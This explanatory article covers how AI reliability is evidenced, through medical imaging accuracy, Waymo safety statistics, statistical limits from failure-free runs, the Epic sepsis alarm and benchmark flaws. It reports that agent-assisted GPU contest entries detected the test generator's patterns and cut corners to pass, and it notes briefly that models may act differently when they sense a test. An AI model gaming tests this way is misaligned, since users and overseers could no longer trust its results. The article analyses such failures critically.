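# Evidence that an AI system works: testing, verification and what people without technical training can rely on

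## What it means to say that an AI system works

An artificial intelligence (AI) system works if it does what people rely on it to do. Engineers, auditors and courts can investigate whether it does by testing the system, reading its code, proving theorems about it, or checking its answers one at a time. Most people who depend on AI can do none of this. They are laypersons, meaning people who use an AI system, or live with its decisions, without the training to assess it directly. They usually have only someone else's assurance that the system is reliable.

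Suppose a company offers a clinic a program that reads chest X-rays, and the salesman describes it as "97% accurate". He may mean that the program was right about 97% of the X-rays in a test where the diagnoses were already known. The clinic's manager probably takes him to mean that it will do about as well on the clinic's own patients. A patient looking at her own X-ray takes the figure to mean that there is a 97% chance the program is right about her. The company could have excellent evidence for the claim about the test and none for the other two.

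### The evidence each claim needs

To back the claim about the test, the company has to show which X-rays it used, how it established the right answers, and how many patients had each disease. The number of patients with the disease matters because a program can score high accuracy on a rare disease without detecting any cases. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a program called hChestXR on the X-rays of 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, which used CT scans to confirm what each patient had. For pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), the program's accuracy was 98%. But only 21 of the 940 patients had a pneumothorax visible on the X-ray, so a program that answered "no" every time would have scored 97.8%.

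Doctors therefore prefer two other figures, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program correctly clears. Sensitivity in this trial ranged from 91% for fractures to 64% for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung.

The claim about use is a prediction, and a test score supports it only as far as the test resembles the clinic. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. A clinic's patients may fall outside even that wider population. In *NeuroPlast*, a study of medical image classifiers, one chest X-ray model scored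 97.9% on images from the same collection of children's X-rays in Guangzhou that had supplied its training data. It scored 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, where it still caught nearly every case of pneumonia but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the people without it.

The drop can also be small. The models in *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* lost only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points at outside institutions, on a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. Since the original score can't be used to predict the size of the drop, the natural way to find out whether a tool works in a clinic is to test it on that clinic's own patients. The American College of Radiology (ACR), in its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), tells practices to run such a test before they start using a tool, and afterwards to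 keep watching for drift, a gradual loss of performance.

The 98% is misleading when applied to the patient's one X-ray. hChestXR detected 19 of the 21 patients with a pneumothorax and, at a specificity of 98%, raised a false alarm for roughly 18 of the other 919. It was therefore right only about half the time when it reported a pneumothorax, but more than 99% of the time when it reported none. All these patients had also needed a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most. Where pneumothorax is rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false, other things being equal. To know whether the program is right about her, the patient needs evidence about her own case, such as a CT scan or a radiologist's examination of the spot that the program marked.

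### Specification, operating conditions and reliability

All of this assumes that people agree on what counts as a right answer. A specification states what a system is supposed to do, precisely enough to tell success from failure. "Finds disease on chest X-rays" is too vague. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a comparison of two commercial programs, CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 1,981 of them on the matching X-rays. If the specification is to find what the patient has, almost half the abnormalities are out of reach. If it is to find what a radiologist could reasonably see, missing the others doesn't count against the program. Basar and colleagues used the second specification. They also excluded nodules under 6 millimetres and credited a finding only when the program's box was in the right place on the image.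 These choices are defensible, but different ones would have given the same program a different score.

Operating conditions are a system's inputs, users and surroundings in real use. For the clinic, they include the patients' ages and illnesses, the make of the X-ray machine, whether patients stand at a fixed unit or lie under a portable one, and whether a radiologist or a tired junior doctor at night reads the output.

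Reliability is the probability that a system performs as specified, per use or per hour, under stated operating conditions. For the X-ray program, the natural unit is one X-ray. For a heart monitor that runs all day, it would be an hour. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly require anyone who calls an AI system reliable to define failure, describe the conditions of use, and produce evidence that fits both. A claim that a system is "97% accurate" does not meet any of these requirements on its own.

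AI researchers also use "reliability" more loosely, often to mean consistency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It scores consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the fraction of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. This is a reasonable measure of consistency, but a clinic that asked for a reliable program would not accept one that was always wrong.

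### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that it does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology*, by Matthews, Hedin and Canellas, explains the difference as engineers usually do, with verification being about building the product correctly and validation about building the right product.

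A system can pass verification and still fail validation. hChestXR looks for seven findings, including fractures, fluid and pneumothorax. If it met its specification perfectly for all seven, but a hospital ward bought it mainly to check whether feeding tubes were in the right place, it would not meet the ward's need, because tubes are not on the list. Verification can also give a more certain result than validation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that engineers can in principle verify a system with perfect accuracy, since they are comparing one definite thing with another. Validation depends on assumptions about the world outside the system, and they regard getting those assumptions right as often the hardest and most error-prone part of the job.

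People do not use these words consistently. ACR (2025) warned NIST that regulators and others in healthcare may say "validation" where standards bodies would say "evaluation", a term that covers any systematic assessment. In August 2026, NIST was still inviting comments on how to define both verification and validation, in the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). In a brochure, "clinically validated" may therefore mean only that someone has tested the program.

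### How a learned model differs from a written program

The clinic's X-ray machine already contains ordinary software. It might include a rule that switches off the beam when the dose reaches a set limit. A programmer wrote that rule, and another programmer can read it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers build confidence in this kind of software when lives depend on it. The engineers list the hazards, write requirements that would prevent them, turn the requirements into a specification, and turn the specification into code. They then show that the specification satisfies the requirements, that the code satisfies the specification, and that anything extra in the code does no harm. This method requires a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts behave.

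A program that reads X-rays contains ordinary code too, but its judgement comes from a learned model: a system whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, that training has set. There are often millions or billions of them. According to its maker's manual, hChestXR learned from more than 300,000 X-rays. No line in it describes a pneumothorax, and reading the weights one by one would not turn up such a description. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the understanding that their method needs infeasible for models like this. The developer's hope is that a model which gives the right answers on its training examples will also give them on similar cases. (Their own advice is to put as little trust as possible in the learned part and surround it with simpler systems that engineers *can* understand. They concede that this is difficult when the simpler system would itself have to recognise what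 is in a picture.)

Learned models usually lack a complete specification. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what distinguishes a pneumothorax from a fold of skin on a chest X-ray, which is largely why developers train a model on examples instead. The examples take the place of a definition, but they don't establish the correct answer for cases unlike any of them. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) acknowledges that some requirements cannot be made definite enough to verify or test.

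An AI system's answers can also vary between runs. An image classifier will normally give the same answer to the same image, but a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required four correct answers out of four on each of four closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. They had picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use, but scores did fall under the stricter test.

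An average score can hide differences in how steady a system's results are on individual questions, which matter to someone with only one question to ask. NIST found that a group of language models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about simple tables and a set of logic puzzles, but their results on any given question were steadier for the word problems.

Learned models also change quickly. Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in July 2026 and published in November, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after the questions were written. One model they had used to select the questions was no longer available when the evaluation began, because its provider had started sending requests to a successor. When ordinary software is updated, an engineer can often trace which functions the change affects, whereas retraining a model can shift any of its behaviour.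 Pan and colleagues therefore treat evidence as expiring when the model changes, or when the tools and documents it draws on change. If the clinic ran its trial on last year's version, it needs new evidence for the current one.

### Who can see what

The evidence about an AI system is divided among people who each see part of it. Developers have the weights, the training data and the results of their own tests, but NIST observes that developers are unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use the model. The user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. In the clinic, the user is a radiologist, who is an expert on X-rays but quite possibly not on neural networks. She sees the program's marks and, if somebody keeps track, learns over months which were wrong. The affected person is the patient, who may see only one line in a letter.

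Auditors are outsiders who examine a system on other people's behalf. They see only what the developer chooses or is obliged to show them, which may not be much. Basar and colleagues had only yes-or-no outputs, not the underlying scores, so they could not check whether the program's confidence matched its success rate, or what would have happened with a stricter threshold.

Regulators can demand documents and keep a product off the market, but they generally assess the product rather than its performance in a particular clinic. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found that a tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration frequently disagreed with radiologists' reports in clinical use. The disagreement alone does not establish who was wrong, but it shows why somebody has to keep checking a tool's performance after approval.

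### Trust and grounds for trust

A patient may trust an X-ray program because the clinic is clean and the doctor is kind. If the program is good, her trust does her no harm, but she has been lucky. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) distinguishes a belief produced by a reliable process from one whose holder can also give reasons for thinking the process reliable. In its example, a rescue robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may treat the label as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Whether an output is a sound basis for belief can therefore depend on who is reading it.

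Few patients will ever learn an X-ray program's limits from their own experience. Schmidt and Blatt think most people will have to rely on certifiers for reasons to trust an AI system. Matthews and colleagues want developers and operators to be responsible for supplying evidence, which users now often have to find for themselves. Both proposals address how evidence reaches people, not whether it exists.

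Any AI system that people are told to rely on raises two questions. Is there adequate evidence that it works, in the sense that matters to the person relying on it? And can a layperson tell that it works? A yes to either question does not imply a yes to the other. Basar and colleagues published the figures needed to interpret "98% accurate" for pneumothorax, and a patient could look them up, but she would first have to know that the number to look for is 21.

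## What a run of successes shows about the chance of failure

Suppose the clinic runs its X-ray program on 1,000 patients, checks every answer and finds no mistakes. The program's failure rate might be zero, or it might be one in 5,000, in which case a trial of 1,000 patients would turn up no mistakes about four times out of five. The trial can't distinguish these two possibilities, but it can rule out high failure rates, and a short calculation gives the cut-off.

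### The limit that a clean run sets

Call the chance of failure on each use p. The chance of a success is then 1 − p, and if the uses are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left standing is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the clinic can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on no more than 3 patients in 1,000. At that rate, a program that reads 50,000 X-rays a year could still make 150 errors annually.

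A single failure loosens the limit a good deal. The cut-off is now the value of p at which "no failures or one" has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

If one of n tests fails, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 4.7/n, or 0.47% for 1,000 tests. Two failures raise it to 6.3/n and three to 7.8/n. A tester who dismisses one failure as a fluke and reports 3/n, the limit for no failures, is therefore claiming a much lower limit than the trial supports.

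Lowering the limit on the chance of failure tenfold takes ten times as many tests. That is practical when each test is quick and people can tolerate an occasional failure.

### Failures that must almost never happen

Some systems must be far more reliable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the usual requirement for critical systems on airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one critical system each would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft actually carries many critical systems.

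Applied to hours instead of uses, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at the same time would need about 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and examined two ways of shortening the wait. One was to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. On that trend, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would alone take about 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence).

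Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In a military-style command system they analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

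The other way was to have separate teams write the same program and use the answer that most versions gave. Suppose three versions each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will rarely be wrong together, and the system will fail about once in a hundred million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the chance of failure could be as high as 1% in every hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli add that showing shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing the whole system is reliable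 enough.

Their argument applies to systems that take in data many times a second, such as flight controls. They calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing, if each input could be tested in a tenth of a second. An X-ray program is closer to this case, but somebody would have to supply the right answer for every test image.

Littlewood and Strigini also ask what a clean run says about the future. They imagine an observer who starts with no idea how often the system fails. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of lasting another t hours at

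t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives only an even chance of another thousand. This agrees with the rule of three, since the same observer would be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 3/t₀. The even chance comes from averaging over all the rates that are still possible, including the high ones.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can conclude more, but most of their confidence then comes from that reason and not from the tests. Someone who believes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed it beforehand. A developer's track record doesn't supply that much confidence. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the eleventh a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, chance of success. Formal proof offers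 a way around this limit but has its own difficulties.

The problem also appears in safety standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while another part acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Driverless cars

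Cars are a good test case because people have driven enough miles to give a dependable death rate for comparison. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same calculation in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

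By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had covered almost that distance, driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. That doesn't settle the question about deaths, since RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant one. The data are much stronger for more common harms. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

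| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

Even with only three crashes, the rule for three failures gives an upper limit of 7.8 in 271.3 million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo includes a crash in this row only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and it lists cases as unknown when it can't get the report. Dozens of crashes would have to be missing for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

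The figures for single cities need more careful reading. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, average human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and drivers no better than average would still have had none roughly 15% of the time.

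#### How the human figure is made

Automated vehicles and human drivers are hard to compare fairly because companies and people report different sets of crashes. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. For years, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while people often leave minor crashes unreported. Federal agencies estimate that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone go unreported.

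Waymo starts from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the missing 32%. This widens the gap, but without it Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for airbag deployments or serious injuries. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data don't show when people drive.

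The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, took a different approach to the reporting problem. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22% of them to the police. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2026). That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with injuries, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a rate 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

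Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting is subjective. But human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over that distance, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had mistakenly dismissed about 140 reportable crashes. They relied on Waymo for the mileage, and they could not calculate rates for its competitors because those companies publish little or no mileage data.

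The data contained no deaths. By the rule of three, 50 million miles without a death is compatible with a rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate in RAND's calculation. The absence of deaths is therefore almost no evidence of whether the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

#### Objections to the comparison

The figure for human drivers includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the result but considers the standard too low. Waymo would also like a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, did allow for the age of the cars. It found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers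 in recent models.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars often have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo replies that its injury count covers everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its better reply is that airbag crashes are down by the same 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard.

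The hardest objection to answer with more of the same miles is about where the cars drive. Analysts have pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

 The same announcement, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calls for a better federal system for monitoring automated vehicles.

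### Tasks with many steps

Reading an X-ray is a single step, but AI systems also work as agents, which carry out a task by taking one action after another with little supervision. If every step has to succeed and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the chances of success at each step multiplied together. An agent that succeeds on 98% of steps will complete a 20-step task only 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would need to succeed on 99.74% of steps, and demonstrating that would take nearly 1,200 tests of a step without a failure.

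Multiplying success rates gives too pessimistic an estimate when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. It can also mislead when failures cluster, as they did in Kelly and colleagues' test of easy questions. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have passed the stricter test, which required 16 correct answers in a row, about 70% of the time. It actually passed 92.4% of the time.

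This is because the model kept failing the same questions. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times, so someone whose question it got wrong would gain almost nothing by asking again. Other models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model missed every time and half from those it missed only sometimes.

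A second opinion from a different model may not help much either. In one test using four versions of a spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together drew 11. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern in programs written by people.

### When the rule of three breaks down

The limit of 3/n holds only for inputs like those in the test. If a system makes no errors on a set of easy X-rays, the limit applies only to easy X-rays. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no method for predicting its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. Tests that do not resemble real use are common, and a separate section covers them.

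The tests must also be independent. If the clinic runs 100 X-rays through its program ten times each, it has 1,000 results. But an image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same image, so the clinic has run only 100 independent tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 3%. Failures in use may not be independent either. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one fault can affect many cars on the same day, even if the average failure rate over a year looks very low.

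The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit to how much worse a bad fix can make the system. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours should restart after every change. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would leave too few for a comparison. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how its cars have affected road safety so far, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate of next month's release. For that release, Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

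In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a compromise between pooling all the evidence and starting again after each change. Testers would record which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions. The method should work best for parts with clear boundaries, such as a check that blocks large refunds, and worst for a retrained model, in which any behaviour may have changed.

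Finally, the limit holds only if somebody notices the failures. If checkers catch only half of them, the limit after a run with no observed failures doubles to 6/n. They may catch fewer than half when a chatbot gives plausible wrong answers or an X-ray program misses a small tumour. The tumour may be found years later, when nobody connects it with the program.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

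Waiting for rare failures takes too long, so researchers try to estimate their frequency from events they can observe. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But this method covers only crashes that humans got into, so it can't measure any new kinds that the software might cause.

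Srivastava instead estimates a rare harm by multiplying the chance that a system fails, the chance that a failure gets past the safeguards and does harm, and the average severity of that harm. Testers can measure the second factor by provoking failures instead of waiting for them. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the safeguards miss one failure in 1,000. A few thousand tests of each part would then give an estimate of one harmful failure in a million uses. However, the provoked failures must be of the kinds that arise in practice. Srivastava also warns about under-reporting and shared causes, and does not present the formula as a validated forecasting method.

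Language models allow a finer measurement than pass or fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each question in a sample, even when that probability was far too small for the answer to appear in an ordinary test. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as the sample grew, so the researchers could extend the trend to much larger numbers of questions. Their forecasts held up for as many as a thousand times more questions than they had tested. The method works only for a harm that testers already know to look for, and only if later users ask similar kinds of questions. Even a thousandfold extension takes a test of 1,000 questions only to a million, which a popular chatbot can receive in less than a day.

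## Why systems that pass their tests can fail in use

A test is a good guide to how a system will perform in use when the test cases are a fair sample of those it will handle later. The sample is not fair if the system's builders had already seen the test cases, if the cases were used in its training, or if the system is later applied to patients or problems unlike those in the test. Recent language models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently as a result.

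### Fitting the program to the test

In the summer of 2026, GPU MODE, a community of people who program graphics processors (GPUs), held four public contests to write fast mathematical routines. Two were for QR factorization, which splits a square table of numbers, or matrix, into two simpler matrices that multiply back to the original. Scientific programs use it to fit curves and solve equations. The organisers invited entries from "you and your agents", and some participants reported building theirs with AI coding agents. One of these participants made more than 1,500 submissions in two weeks. In the second QR contest, the winning routine ran 107 times faster than the baseline, a standard routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

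That contest ran each entry on 22 test cases, then timed it on 12 more and checked those answers too. To pass, an answer had to contain only finite numbers and keep two measures of error below set limits. The five leading entries passed every check. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) then tested the five on 1,050 further cases. The study used the same checker, test-case generator and model of GPU as the contest, and spread the new cases evenly over ten families of matrix.

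| Entry | Official scored cases failed (of 12) | Audit cases failed (of 1,050) | Share of audit cases | Families with a failure (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 | 15% | 9 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 | 4% | 2 |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 | 31% | 9 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 | 0.3% | 1 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 | 34% | 10 |
| NVIDIA baseline | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Some of the failures were severe. At three of the matrix sizes, the winning routine returned infinite or undefined values for every matrix in which some columns only repeated information from others.

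Four of the five entries contained code that detected the generator's own constructions and treated them differently. When one of these entries received a batch of matrices with 1,024 columns each, it checked four of the matrices. If those four matched a pattern in which many columns add almost nothing, it processed only 768 columns of each matrix in the batch. This saves time on the contest's matrices, but in a user's batch the four checked matrices could match the pattern while others don't.

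This can happen without any intent to deceive, because anyone who tries 1,500 versions and keeps whichever scores best will end up with a program that fits the test. By the rule of three, 34 passes on randomly chosen cases would still have left room for a failure rate of about 9%. Three of the five entries failed more often than that in the audit, so either the official cases were easier or the entries had been fitted to them. The fourth-place entry used its own fast methods on some inputs and fell back on a standard routine for others, and all three of its failures came from its own methods.

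The percentages in the table are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the audit gave each family of matrix equal weight and a user might never meet some of them. Fountoulakis and colleagues also did not rerun the QR failures in a fresh software environment, as they did for two other kinds of routine. But the pattern held across all four contests. All twenty leading entries had passed the scored cases in their own contest, and eighteen failed on further inputs. (NVIDIA's software was not perfect either. In the contest for another operation, eigendecomposition, its routine failed the checker on 38 inputs and gave up on two more.)

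The audit also found that the checker was too lenient with the largest matrices. The researchers tested it with answers from a routine they had deliberately made inaccurate by keeping only 8 of the 24 significant binary digits in each input number. The checker rejected 619 of the 1,050 answers overall, but only 49 of the 450 for the largest matrices, because it allows more error as matrix size increases. A pass on a large matrix was therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than a pass on a small one, though the leaderboard treated them the same.

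Language models can learn a test without anybody writing special code, because developers train them on text from the internet, where many test questions and answers are published. To check for this, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of a popular set of school arithmetic questions (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

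Memorisation has since affected harder tests. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software that the industry had used to compare models' coding ability. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original programmer's fix, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some of the tasks.

The remedy in both cases is to test the system on a set of questions that the developer has not seen. The GPU audit shows that such a set takes little effort to produce when a generator already exists. For a numerical routine, checking every answer as it comes out is even better.

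### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Even when a developer has never seen the test, a system's score may not carry over to a different hospital. The best-known case is an alarm for sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within days. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, built the alarm into its product, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the system gives a higher risk score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

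Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested the system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), using 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the alarm setting they studied, the system missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, so a doctor who answered the alarms would have examined about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The system did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

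Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the system first, as a hospital should before using it. Changing the alarm's threshold would have reduced missed cases but added false alarms, or the reverse. It would not have improved the score of 0.63, which measures how well the system ranks patients and doesn't depend on the threshold. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have improved that score.

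Part of the gap arose because Epic had developed the model with the help of billing codes for sepsis, while Wong and colleagues identified sepsis by clinical criteria. The model also used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already started to suspect an infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using about 77,000 patients at the same hospitals. When they counted the model's scores from the whole stay, the area under the curve was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they used only scores from before the doctor first ordered a blood culture. The headline figure was therefore a poor measure of how well the model gave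 early warning, which was the reason to buy it.

Epic has since changed the product. The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. Epic had also begun recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients' data before using it. The 2021 figures describe an older version and should not be quoted against the current one.

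American rules have changed less. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies that sell certified records software to tell hospitals how they tested their predictive tools, including whether anyone tested them on outside data. It doesn't require a local test, and in December 2025 the health department proposed removing its AI part. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance recommending that hospitals validate and monitor AI tools locally. The American College of Radiology offers similar voluntary advice for imaging.

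Many hospitals do run such tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Paige Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals in a national survey used predictive models, and that 61% of those had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients. A patient has no easy way to find out whether her hospital has done so.

### When a benchmark's name promises too much

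What an AI benchmark's questions test often differs from what its name suggests, much as a billing code for sepsis differs from sepsis itself. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring What Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About half were designed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without clearly defining it. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many of the reported differences between models could have been due to chance.

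A test's answer key can be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error. The share was 57% among the virology questions they examined, so a model could score 100% in virology only by matching the examiners' mistakes.

Agents are also difficult to test because testers have to judge from the state of the world afterwards whether the agent did its job. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues examined a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline customers. Some requests were against the airline's rules, so the right outcome was an unchanged booking, and an agent that did nothing scored 38%.

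Errors in a test can also lower a score. OpenAI reviewed 138 of the SWE-bench tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that would reject a correct repair, so models had probably solved some of the tasks they were marked as failing.

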